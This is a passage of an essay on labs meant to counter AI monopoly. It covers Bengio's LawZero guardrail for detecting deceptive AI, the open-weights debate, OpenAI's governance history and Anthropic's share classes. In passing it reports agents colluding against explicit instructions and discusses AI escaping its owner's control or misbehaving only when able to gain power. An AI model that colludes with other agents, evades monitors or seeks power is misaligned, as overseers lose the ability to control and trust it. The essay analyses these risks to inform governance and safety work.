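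LawZero began with about 15 staff and $30 million, which Bengio expected to last about 18 months. He wanted to demonstrate the method first, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at frontier scale. His reason, quoted in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, is that the guardrail must be "at least as smart as the AI agent" it monitors. A watchdog of this kind therefore needs many of the same resources as a counterweight lab.

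In September 2026 Canada and Germany committed 300 million Canadian dollars (a little over 200 million US dollars) to LawZero. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that LawZero will use the money to hire researchers, open a Berlin office and set up its own computing infrastructure in Canada. Anthropic spends about that much on compute every two days. Bengio says LawZero has a plan to secure billions more.

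Even a very good guardrail would restrain a company only if the company used it, and a developer seeking dominance would be unlikely to install one unless a government forced it to. LawZero's research therefore addresses the risk of AI escaping its owner's control better than the risk of an owner seeking too much power. Scientist AI could even help such an owner, because an honest predictor can help plan an attack as well as stop one. Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, reports that Bengio recruited a prominent board partly to keep the technology from becoming "a tool of domination".

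### What the balance of power needs

Bengio's network and the early OpenAI share the hope that AIs will restrain each other. In March 2016 a fact-checker from *Wired* magazine asked Brockman whether OpenAI believed that putting the best AI in as many hands as possible was humanity's best protection. Brockman replied that many agents with about the same capabilities "could keep any one bad actor in check", but added that he wouldn't claim to have all the answers. Altman had told Levy that most people are good and together contain the few who aren't, so many AIs should be able to do the same.

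Zuckerberg's essay argues, for example, that one person with a superintelligent lawyer could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are today. It also argues that one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use them to find and fix the weaknesses first. Whether these examples apply to a struggle for power depends on four conditions.

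To restrain each other, the AIs must have similar ability. Giving everyone the same model does not make them equal, because whoever has more chips can run more copies or let each copy think for longer. Zuckerberg counts this as an advantage, since police forces and armies will have more compute than criminals. But an ordinary citizen or a small country would likewise be at a disadvantage against a company with a million chips.

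Zuckerberg accepts that AI which improves itself could upset the balance. If a system learned to get 100 times as much intelligence out of the same amount of electricity, he supposes, its owner would need just over 1 per cent of the world's compute to outmatch everyone else combined. His main remedy is for companies to build so much compute that most of it can serve people's own goals. That would not be enough by itself, because with 5 per cent of the world's compute the improved system would still have about five times the effective compute of all the others, unless its methods spread to them quickly. He also suggests that several labs might reach self-improvement at about the same time. That would do more to preserve the balance, and a counterweight lab could be one of those labs.

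Defence must also be able to match attack. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) describes a hypothetical case where it can't, because engineering a destructive microorganism becomes cheap while protecting against it remains extremely expensive. Having equally capable AI then doesn't help the defender, and every additional owner adds to the danger. If each owner had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of releasing the organism in a given year, the annual risk would be about 1 per cent with ten owners and 63 per cent with 1,000.

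Software favours defenders more, because they can repair a flaw once they find it. Zuckerberg says that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used open models to patch vulnerabilities after a security incident. This is good evidence that open models can help with repairs, but weaker evidence that they would have prevented the incident.

The owners must have different interests, and at least one must be willing to confront an offender. In Hadshar's scenario, this condition fails when the government merges the rival projects. Shared ownership could weaken it more gradually. Amazon and Google, for example, both own part of Anthropic. Bostrom recommends that AI developers hold shares in each other, because a company that profits from a rival's success has less reason to neglect safety to win. But it also has less reason to stop that rival from gaining too much power.

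Bostrom doubts that competing AIs would stay in balance for long without a state strong enough to regulate them. In the comparison with Zuckerberg's lawyers, the state provides a judge and police who enforce the verdict. Bostrom's less attractive comparison is Europe in the 17th century, where the AIs are the great powers and people are small principalities hoping to survive by joining the winning alliance. A counterweight lab may therefore depend on government, even though it is supposed to make government less necessary.

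Finally, the AIs must obey their owners. Several AIs might restrain each other and still harm people. Bostrom observes that competition between modern humans did little for the other human species that once shared the planet with them. The AIs might also cooperate with each other. Bengio wrote in October 2026 that companies had already released agents that colluded against explicit instructions. AIs might also fail together if they shared a design. Bostrom thinks open development makes this more likely, because labs will copy each other's code instead of inventing their own. The same problem could affect Bengio's network, where the labs would share their discoveries.

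Bostrom adds that if having many AIs did help people stay in control, a single developer might be best placed to create them, since it could make them equally capable. That might protect people from a disobedient AI, but it would not protect them from the developer.

Zuckerberg expects customer demand to make agents obedient. He argues that people will not trust an agent with their private affairs unless it serves their goals, so if billions of people use such agents, developers must have succeeded in making them serve their users. This is the weakest step in the essay. People often use products that they don't fully trust, and although they notice when an agent books the wrong flight, they can't easily notice a flaw that appears only when the agent has a chance to gain power.

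### Alexander's objection and Sutskever's reply

Alexander published his essay on 17 December 2015, six days after OpenAI's launch. It begins with a parable set in the 1920s. A group that fears a monopoly on atomic bombs discovers a kind that anyone can build from car parts, but that destroys half the world if the builder makes a mistake. The group sends instructions to every household so that no country can monopolise the bomb, and both hemispheres are destroyed within a week.

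Levy had asked the founders about "Dr. Evil", who would use AI maliciously. Alexander was more worried about "Dr. Amoral", a careless builder who means no harm but wants to finish first. "Dr. Good", the careful builder, spends years testing an AI before switching it on. Dr. Amoral skips the tests, and so will win any fair race. Dr. Good hopes that the best researchers will see the danger and join the careful side, giving it a head start. But if Dr. Good publishes every discovery, Dr. Amoral can download the work and switch the AI on while Dr. Good is still testing, so the most careless builder sets the pace for everyone.

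A malicious person with an ordinary AI faces many others with AIs just as good. But if a careless builder creates the first superintelligence and loses control of it, nobody has a comparable AI to use as a counterweight. Alexander thinks a malicious person who could control a superintelligence would almost be good news, because it would mean somebody had solved the harder problem of control.

The objection depends on a fast takeoff and on AI being hard to control. Alexander agrees that if AI improves slowly, there will probably be many similar AIs and time to correct them, and OpenAI's plan makes the most sense. He expects faster progress, partly because evolution took about 20 million years to get from cows to early humans with spears, but only tens of thousands of years to get from there to nuclear weapons. This is poor evidence for a fast takeoff, because people tens of thousands of years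 ago had much the same brains as people today, and accumulated knowledge made most of the difference. The estimates of returns to AI research are more directly relevant to takeoff speed, but they don't settle the question.

Alexander also argues that openness is the wrong remedy for monopoly, whether AI progress is slow or fast. If a company gains power slowly, the government will notice and break it up, as American officials threatened to do with Microsoft. AI could become able to defeat the US military before the government noticed only if progress were very fast, and in that case publishing the research would offer the same power to Dr. Evil. The argument is strong but leaves out the cases in between. A company might take a year or two to become too powerful, while a government that depended on its services did nothing. Britain was slow to act against the East India Company for similar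 reasons.

This position depends on a judgement about which outcome is worse. Alexander would rather live under constitutional government than under Google, but he thinks rule by Google would be a much smaller disaster than human extinction. Someone who thinks extinction unlikely, or a permanent dictatorship almost as bad, could accept all his reasoning about Dr. Amoral and still want to spread AI widely.

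The essay argues against publishing, so it applies much less to a counterweight lab that keeps its work secret. What the lab publishes also matters, because many careless builders who couldn't afford to train a frontier model from a research paper could afford to run published weights.

Musk received a link to the essay on 2 January 2016 and forwarded it to his co-founders. Sutskever replied within an hour that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy" for recruitment for the time being. In March, Brockman similarly told *Wired* that giving away research was best in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately.

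Sutskever's reply deals with part of the objection. Early research will probably have spread by the time AI becomes dangerous, whether or not a lab publishes it, so early openness does little harm. But a lab that plans to stop sharing must recognise the right moment, and in a fast takeoff it might have only weeks to do so. Bostrom also points out that if a developer can reverse its openness, others cannot treat that openness as a credible promise to share advanced AI. OpenAI later stopped publishing most of its research.

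### Bostrom on what to share

Bostrom's paper separates several things that a developer can be open about, and reaches a different judgement on each.

| What the developer shares | Main effects | Bostrom's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific ideas and source code | Others catch up more easily, so a leader finds it harder to pause for safety | Cheap while advanced AI is far off, costly near the end |
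| Safety methods and risk analysis | Outsiders can find dangers that insiders overlook | Clearly good, if little else leaks with them |
| Present abilities and forecasts | Society can prepare and governments know when to step in, but rivals may hurry | Mixed |
| Goals, plans and governance | Rivals who expect to benefit from a project have less reason to race it | Generally good |

A counterweight lab could therefore be very open about its rules, safety work and intentions while keeping its models secret. This openness would help it set norms, but would not give anyone else the means to resist the leader.

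Only sharing science and code directly reduces the chance that one developer monopolises AI. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their compute and data, and more of them can work near the frontier. Bostrom expects this openness to favour those who are already rich and powerful, including governments, because they can buy or control computing power. But a secret breakthrough could happen in any lab. He thinks one company or small group is more likely to make a decisive discovery than to gain a similar advantage by controlling most of the world's chips.

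But openness could also help a small group to take control. Suppose that enough chips already exist and only one idea is missing. In a closed world, each lab must discover everything for itself, which strongly favours large labs. In an open one, a tiny group could add the last idea to everyone else's work. Take one lab with 1,000 researchers and 100 labs with ten each. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab's chance of being first rises with the square of its size in the closed world, and in proportion to its size in the open one. The small labs together would then have about a 1 per cent chance of being first in the closed world and a 50 per cent chance in the open one.

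That danger looks smaller now than in 2017, because training a frontier model takes so much compute that a tiny group that found the last missing idea would struggle to use it. Publishing research openly today would mainly help companies and governments that already have large data centres. It could turn a monopoly into an oligopoly, which is an improvement for anyone who fears a single ruler, but it would not give most people much power.

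Bostrom also distinguishes control of the future by a small group from a singleton, a central world authority that could represent everyone. Openness makes both less likely. He welcomes the lower chance of small-group control, but he fears that a world with no central authority might be unable to stop somebody from releasing the destructive microorganism he describes. When he considers only the risk of permanent catastrophe, he tentatively judges the political effects of openness to be negative overall. Someone who distrusts any world authority would disagree, even if they shared his view of AI.

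The paper does not cover open weights. Publishing weights spreads AI capabilities more directly than publishing code does, and a developer can do it without explaining its methods. Bostrom's distinction between early and late openness still applies to open weights.

### The dispute in 2026

The argument resumed in July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese labs. On 24 July a group of technology companies replied with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By early August it had 235 corporate signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and OpenAI, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

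Most of the letter is about access, competition and customers' control over their own data. Its safety argument, which resembles Brockman's, is that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect attacks and practise against them. The signatories add that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, because outsiders may not be able to see when one goes wrong. They admit that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that altered versions are hard to trace.

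The signatories ask the government not to restrict open models prematurely, but none of them promises to publish one. OpenAI and Google could therefore sign while keeping their best models closed. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) suggests that a company's source of income helps predict its position. Nvidia gains from open weights because it sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, while Anthropic sells access to closed models.

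Zuckerberg made the broader case in the Wall Street Journal a few days later. Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) quotes him as calling balance of power "the foundation of safety". His August essay adds that the most dangerous course would be for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. Meta's own releases have done little to prevent this. Nolan's *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (2026) reports that Meta designed the open models it published with the essay to run on a laptop. These models may be very useful, but they can't restrain a frontier model.

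Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign the letter. In a statement Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei agreed that open weights increase access, competition and customers' control, and said the company had never called for a ban. He rejected the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. For example, he said a capable model might quickly help someone make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while producing and distributing a vaccine would take years even if everything went well.

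Amodei's greatest fear is an authoritarian government with better AI than the United States. A ban on open models would not prevent this, because a government might train the most dangerous model in secret for its army and security services. He would instead end sales of advanced chips to China, act against large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

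Critics thought Anthropic was protecting its business. The Next Web quotes one as saying that open weights compete with its "corporate economic strategy". The company has an obvious interest, but so do the signatories, and neither interest affects whether a vaccine can keep up with an engineered virus. Anthropic instead helps defenders through Project Glasswing, which gives approved organisations early use of its cybersecurity models without the weights. This keeps the models away from most attackers, but it also lets Anthropic decide who counts as a defender, which is the kind of dependence that a counterweight is supposed to prevent.

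Amodei and Zuckerberg both value competition, and neither wants to ban open models. They differ most on whether defence can match attack. On biological weapons, Zuckerberg points out that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely used them. He would control the physical materials, speed up the approval of new medicines, and change course if harmful cases appeared. But few people had the necessary skills during those decades, and harmful use may not stay rare if AI supplies them. Changing course would also come too late for weights that people had already downloaded. Amodei therefore has the better argument on biological weapons, though Zuckerberg's case is stronger on software.

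They also disagree about how to find out whether a model is safe. Amodei wants developers to test for dangerous abilities and disobedience before release. Zuckerberg would give the government early versions of new models so it could strengthen critical systems, but warns that delaying American releases by even a month could let foreign rivals get ahead. He relies much more on wide use to reveal problems and on other AIs to contain them.

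People divide less neatly over takeoff speed. On 28 July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research. Amodei and Sutskever signed, and so did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, although his company had signed the open-weights letter. The two positions are compatible if open models are safe enough today and automated research could soon change that. Sutskever proposed something similar in 2016, and the difficulty is still that somebody must decide when to stop releasing models.

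Zuckerberg and Amodei both fear a powerful model that its owner keeps secret. Zuckerberg is thinking of American companies, while Amodei is thinking of foreign governments. Publishing weaker models would not stop either kind of owner, so a counterweight lab would need a model of similar strength.

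## OpenAI as a test of the idea

OpenAI is the first lab founded as a counterweight that went on to reach the frontier. Its founders' emails, many of which became public after Musk sued the others, show what they wanted and when they changed their minds. The record is incomplete because the founders settled a good deal by phone and in person, and each side in the lawsuit had reason to release the messages that helped it.

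### The founding and the money

OpenAI's founders were worried about DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought in 2014. In February 2016, two months after OpenAI's launch, Musk told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He wrote that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* do not explain what DeepMind had done to deserve this description. The fear seems to have come mostly from the quality of its researchers and the size of Google's budget. Musk thought DeepMind's chance of building a true artificial mind would probably pass 10 per cent within two or three years.

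Altman's earliest plan would also have given a few people a great deal of power. In June 2015 he proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Where it was unclear what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. That group never formed, but if the lab succeeded, someone would still have to control what it built.

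OpenAI launched on 11 December 2015 and announced $1 billion in funding commitments. Musk had privately promised to cover whatever other donors did not provide. According to OpenAI (2024), the non-profit received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Together, these amounts are about a seventh of the announced sum. OpenAI published the figures during its dispute with Musk, so it had a motive to make his contribution look small. But the Los Angeles Times article *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* gives a lower figure for Musk, $38 million.

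OpenAI also depended on large companies for its computers. In September 2016 Microsoft offered it $60 million worth of computing for $10 million, on condition that it help promote Microsoft's cloud service. Musk said the terms made him feel nauseous, and Microsoft dropped the condition. At the end of 2018 OpenAI was still renting machines from Google, the company it was meant to counterbalance, and Altman was still working on a deal to move its computing to Microsoft.

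### Sutskever's notes on computing power

On 12 June 2017 Sutskever explained to Musk and Brockman why small labs could no longer keep up. A large computer cluster had once let a lab run many experiments at once, but not run a single large one quickly. He thought running many experiments was much less useful, so a university had still been able to compete with Google. Engineers had since learned to make hundreds of chips work together on one experiment, which let a lab run something 100 times larger in about the same time. Sutskever attributed 95 per cent of progress to running big experiments quickly. He concluded that the smallest cluster a lab needed to compete had become 10 to 100 times larger, and that OpenAI needed ten times as many graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that train neural networks) within a month or two.

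In a second note, on 12 July, Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, then separate from DeepMind, had about 100,000 GPUs and that Facebook's lab had 15,000 to 20,000. OpenAI had 600. He asked for 5,000, which would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year. He also wanted to increase the staff from 55 to 200 by January 2020.

A non-profit could have paid for this first step, since $18 million was less than half of what Musk gave in total, but the following years would have been harder to fund. With 5,000 GPUs, OpenAI would still have had only a twentieth of Google Brain's supply, and Sutskever expected hardware spending to grow exponentially. If an annual bill of $18 million tripled every year, it would reach almost $1.5 billion after four years. In its 2024 account, OpenAI says the founders came to expect that they would need billions of dollars a year, far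 more than they thought a non-profit could raise.

Some of Sutskever's forecasts were badly wrong. He thought robotics should be "completely solved" within three years. He also thought less than $10 billion of hardware could be enough to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI has committed about five times that sum to compute for 2026 alone. But he was right that the cost of staying competitive would keep rising steeply, which mattered most for the lab's future.

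Sutskever also wanted OpenAI to surpass Google. He listed an "overwhelming hardware advantage" among the things the lab needed, and thought exclusive access to chips from a startup called Cerebras would put it far ahead of its competitors. If OpenAI had achieved this, it would have become the new leader, with the same power its founders had feared DeepMind would have.

The founders soon began to doubt the non-profit form. After talking with Musk in July, Brockman reported that Musk thought a non-profit had been right early on but might not be now. Brockman said that he and Sutskever agreed. A week later he set out three stages: a research non-profit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company that also made hardware from 2018, and eventually a government project at an unspecified date.

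### The fight over control

On 11 August 2017, as OpenAI's program was beating leading players of the video game Dota 2 in one-on-one matches, Musk wrote that it was time for the next step and called the wins "the triggering event". The founders spent the next six weeks negotiating over who would control a for-profit OpenAI.

Musk wanted to be chief executive and to own between 50 and 60 per cent of the shares. He proposed a board that would grow to about 16 people, and he would appoint four of them. He wrote on 13 September that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as new members joined. Brockman and Sutskever cared most about who would have control later. Shivon Zilis, who advised both Musk and OpenAI, wrote that their one firm condition was an ironclad agreement that nobody would have absolute control of AGI. They wanted a guarantee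 that power would be distributed after two or three years, whatever happened to them or to Altman.

On 20 September they sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts", which Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces from the court file. They told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he did not want this, but he had also insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. They feared he would change his mind about giving up control once the company was close to AGI. Musk had argued that they could always leave, and they replied that by then the company would matter much more than any individual in it.

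In the email, Brockman and Sutskever connected this to the reason for founding OpenAI. Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an AGI dictatorship, and they shared the fear. They told Musk it would therefore be a bad idea to create a structure in which he "could become a dictator" if he chose to. They told Altman they did not understand why he wanted the CEO title so much, and asked whether AGI was really his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. They also admitted that the prospect of getting rich in two or three years had kept them from raising the question of control sooner.

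Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. He said they could either do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a non-profit, and that he would not fund it until they firmly committed to stay. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit structure, and within days Brockman and Sutskever agreed to keep it.

Musk's position has some merit. Investors who supply most of the money for a new company often control it at first, and he had offered to dilute his power. He also wrote that if everyone else on a good board was against him, he should probably lose. But a promise to give up control later depends on what the person wants when the time comes, and that is when he would have the strongest reasons to keep it. Brockman and Sutskever saw that this objection applied to a counterweight as much as to the lab it was meant to restrain.

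### From non-profit to public benefit corporation

Staying a non-profit did not solve the shortage of money. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever thought a determined effort could raise hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, while Altman was confident only of tens of millions. Altman mentioned that Holden Karnofsky, who helped run a large grant-making foundation, might give $100 million if OpenAI remained a non-profit, but there was no firm offer. The founders also considered selling digital tokens to the public, but dropped the idea after members of the safety team objected and Musk refused to support it. By January 2018 Brockman was reporting some interest from donors and a "very large appetite" from investors.

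That month Musk decided that OpenAI was certain to fail against Google. He proposed attaching it to Tesla, an idea he took from a memo by Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's AI work. Even then, Musk thought, its chance of being a counterweight to Google was small. The other founders refused, and he left the board in February. In December 2018 he said OpenAI had zero chance of mattering compared with Google unless it changed dramatically, and that it needed billions of dollars a year immediately.

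OpenAI raised those billions from investors. In March 2019 it created a "capped-profit" company, in which investors and employees could own shares but earn only a fixed multiple of what they had put in. The limit for the first investors was 100 times, so someone who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and the non-profit would own everything above that. The non-profit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of board members could have a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019 and much more later.

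In a draft of its announcement, OpenAI said it would concentrate on new AI technology, not commercial products. It launched ChatGPT in November 2022. In October 2022, after reading that investors valued the company at $20 billion, Musk texted Altman that this was "a bait and switch". Altman replied that OpenAI had needed capital and had no alternative, and that the new structure let the board cancel all shares if safety required it.

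In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against the interests of shareholders. Ordinary shares replaced those with capped returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the company and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Microsoft held about 27 per cent.

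The foundation exchanged everything above the caps for a fixed share. Suppose the caps had added up to $1 trillion. If OpenAI earned $1 trillion for its owners, the non-profit would have received nothing under the old arrangement, while a 26 per cent share would bring it $260 billion. If OpenAI earned $10 trillion, the non-profit would have received $9 trillion under the old arrangement and would get $2.6 trillion under the new one, plus some extra shares that it can claim if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The change probably made the foundation richer in most ordinary futures. But the foundation gave up most of its protection against the extreme future that the founders had set out to prevent, in which a single company captures a large part of the world's income.

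### The lawsuit

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of "stealing a charity". He asked the court to remove both men, to undo the 2025 restructuring and to award more than $100 billion to OpenAI's non-profit arm. The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026. On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found unanimously that he had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims "as untimely", as Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* reports.

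Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. According to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), the harm also had to have occurred after a cut-off date, which ranged from August 2021 to August 2022 depending on the claim. Musk argued that he grasped the full extent of the change only in 2023. OpenAI answered that he should have known much earlier, and the emails lend this some support. In March 2019 Altman sent Musk the draft announcement of the capped-profit company, and Musk asked only that OpenAI make clear he had no financial interest in it.

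So no court has decided whether OpenAI's leaders broke a charitable promise. The emails support parts of both sides' accounts. Musk accepted in 2017 that the lab might need a for-profit company, provided he controlled it. But when those talks collapsed, the others told him they would continue as a non-profit, and 18 months later they created a company with investors. Musk has said he will appeal. Even a win on timing might not have given him what he wanted, because the attorneys general of California and Delaware had negotiated the terms of the restructuring, and Engadget describes the judge as very reluctant to undo the work of public officials.

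### How OpenAI measures up to its founders' aims

Google's lead shrank and then disappeared. In early 2018 Google had submitted 83 papers to a leading AI conference, while the most active universities had submitted 20 to 30 each. Paper counts were a crude measure, since OpenAI did not encourage its staff to write papers, but Google was clearly ahead. In November 2026 Google's best public model ranked behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded. Counting Musk's xAI, three of the five companies at the frontier grew out of the group that started OpenAI.

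Google deserves some of the credit for this. Its researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it, so Google's openness helped to create its strongest competitor. OpenAI's contribution was to bet on making such models very large, earlier and with more conviction than Google did.

Power has spread much less than the founders hoped. In December 2015 Musk drafted a statement of OpenAI's philosophy, which was to distribute AI as broadly as possible "as an extension of all individual human wills". By 2024 hundreds of millions of people were using the free version of ChatGPT. This spread access to AI but not control over it, because users have no say in how OpenAI trains the next model or whom it serves. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk*, said the trial was a reminder of how far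 the future of AI depends on "a remarkably small group of powerful tech figures". Still, companies other than Google can now build frontier AI, which meets the more modest aim of Altman's first email to Musk.

Whether OpenAI stayed open depends on which promise it is judged by. It keeps its best models closed, though it released the weights of two smaller ones in August 2025. Its leaders defend keeping models closed by pointing to Sutskever's 2016 email, in which "open" meant only sharing the benefits. But that email was private, and Altman had promised the public more. Donors, and researchers who took pay cuts to join, could reasonably have expected more openness than they got.

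OpenAI is no longer the non-profit without financial obligations that Altman described at its launch. It now has shareholders, and investors valued it at $852 billion at the time of the trial. Unlike at most companies of that size, a non-profit still has the legal right to choose the directors, though this may or may not amount to control.

This evidence doesn't show what would have happened without OpenAI. Google might have kept its lead for a decade, or lost it to Facebook, which in 2017 had at least 25 times as many GPUs as OpenAI. Many of the people who built OpenAI would otherwise have worked for one of these two companies. Sutskever came from Google, and Wojciech Zaremba, another founder, turned down a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's lab. They could have extended a large company's lead, or they might have left later to start their own companies, as others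 did.

It is just as hard to know what Google would have done with a longer lead. No company has gained a decisive strategic advantage since 2015, but this is poor evidence that the counterweight worked, because for most of that time AI was too weak to give anyone such an advantage. OpenAI may also have brought dangerous AI closer by starting a race, which would offset at least some of whatever it achieved against Google.

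OpenAI's history also leaves open whether anyone could have kept such a lab non-profit. It shows only that one group found investment much easier to raise than donations. The founders never made the determined appeal for donations that Brockman and Sutskever thought could bring in hundreds of millions. That sum would have lasted a few years at most as costs rose, so the appeal would probably have failed to keep OpenAI at the frontier.

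### Who checks a counterweight that succeeds

Brockman and Sutskever's 2017 warning was about one man, but any lab that overtakes the leader also needs someone who can restrain it. Other labs may do this from outside. Founders have relied on legal structures to do it from inside, and OpenAI's has been tested hardest.

In November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying it had lost confidence in him. Its directors had no duty to make money for shareholders, so they were free to dismiss him even though this could have destroyed much of the company's value. Altman returned five days later. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* attributes the reversal to pressure from Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's employees, who held valuable shares in the company. Almost all the employees had threatened to leave. Two of the directors who had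 voted against Altman, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats. At the trial in 2026, both spoke of concerns about his truthfulness.

People who think the board acted clumsily and explained itself badly may be right that better directors would have prevailed. But although the board could dismiss the chief executive, no legal document could have enabled it to make the researchers stay or Microsoft keep supplying computers, and without them it would have controlled very little. In 2017 Brockman and Sutskever had feared that employees who left would have no power over a successful OpenAI, but in 2023 the threat to leave was enough to defeat the board and helped the chief executive.

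Public officials later had more success. OpenAI had planned to end the non-profit's control of the company, but it dropped that plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. The foundation's right to appoint the company's directors therefore owes much to officials who could have taken OpenAI to court. But when the restructuring took effect, nearly the same people sat on the boards of the foundation and the company, so the foundation's directors would in effect be supervising themselves.

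### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Dario Amodei wrote most of the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles that included a promise to stop competing with a safer project in some circumstances. He and six colleagues left OpenAI over disagreements about AI safety and started Anthropic in 2021, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic's Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). They mainly wanted to develop AI more carefully, not to stop a monopoly. But Anthropic became a counterweight to OpenAI in practice, and in November 2023, the month Altman was dismissed, Amodei rejected a proposal to merge the two companies.

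Investors and customers asked Anthropic that month whether the same thing could happen there. Brian Israel, its general counsel, told them it could not. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, sets out its latest answer. The company separates voting rights from rights to profits by using five classes of shares.

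| Class | Holder | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, adding up to 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Google and Amazon | Almost none | Yes |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| F | A company that belongs to the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
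| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The arrangement protects Anthropic very well against its investors. Nolan (2026), in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*, put the company's latest valuation at $965 billion in June, yet Amazon and Google cannot vote their class N shares on ordinary business. Public investors cannot outvote the founders even if they all agree. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors may put safety ahead of profit without breaching their duty. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the company warns investors it may delay or abandon opportunities for this reason. But the legal status does little to compel directors to put safety first, because under Delaware law only shareholders can sue them for striking the wrong balance.

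The trust is the check on the founders. Anthropic intends it to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company and with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. They cannot dismiss Amodei directly, but they can replace most of the board's directors, and those directors could dismiss him.

In practice the trust has been slower and weaker than this suggests. Kingston, a professor of business ethics, notes that its appointees became a majority of the board only in April 2026, about five years after Anthropic's founding. By early October one of their four seats was empty, which left them with three of the six serving directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that the chief executive could then break a tie, so the person the trust exists to check held the deciding vote. The trustees choose their own successors. The agreement that governs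 the trust is not public, so outsiders cannot tell exactly who could change or dissolve the trust.

thezvi reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. The employees' votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, so those with the most votes plan to give away the most. This should weaken the financial motive that helped to restore Altman. It would not weaken loyalty to the founders, or a sincere belief among the staff that Anthropic must win for the good of the world. OpenAI's employees defeated their board by threatening to leave, and Anthropic's employees would have a formal role in a similar dispute.

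The founders also check each other. Each has one vote on how to use the class F share, so any four of the seven control it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Amodei would need three allies, which is an improvement on what Musk asked for in 2017. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the seven have pledged 80 per cent of their shares to charity and have stayed together since leaving OpenAI. Such unity helps in running a company, but it makes four founders less likely to outvote the other three to stop something.

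The founders' control ends once their holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The trust would then hold the most power in the company. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that directors would begin serving staggered three-year terms, which would make a hostile takeover harder. These rules are sensible for a company that expects to last for generations, but the founders would still be in charge if AI gave its owner a decisive advantage within a few years.

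Anthropic has not yet had a public conflict in which the trust tried to stop the founders from doing something they badly wanted, so its structure has not faced the kind of pressure under which OpenAI's failed. On paper, Anthropic's structure is much better at keeping investors from changing the company's purpose, but it may be no stronger than OpenAI's was against founders who have the support of their staff.

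### Musk's second counterweight

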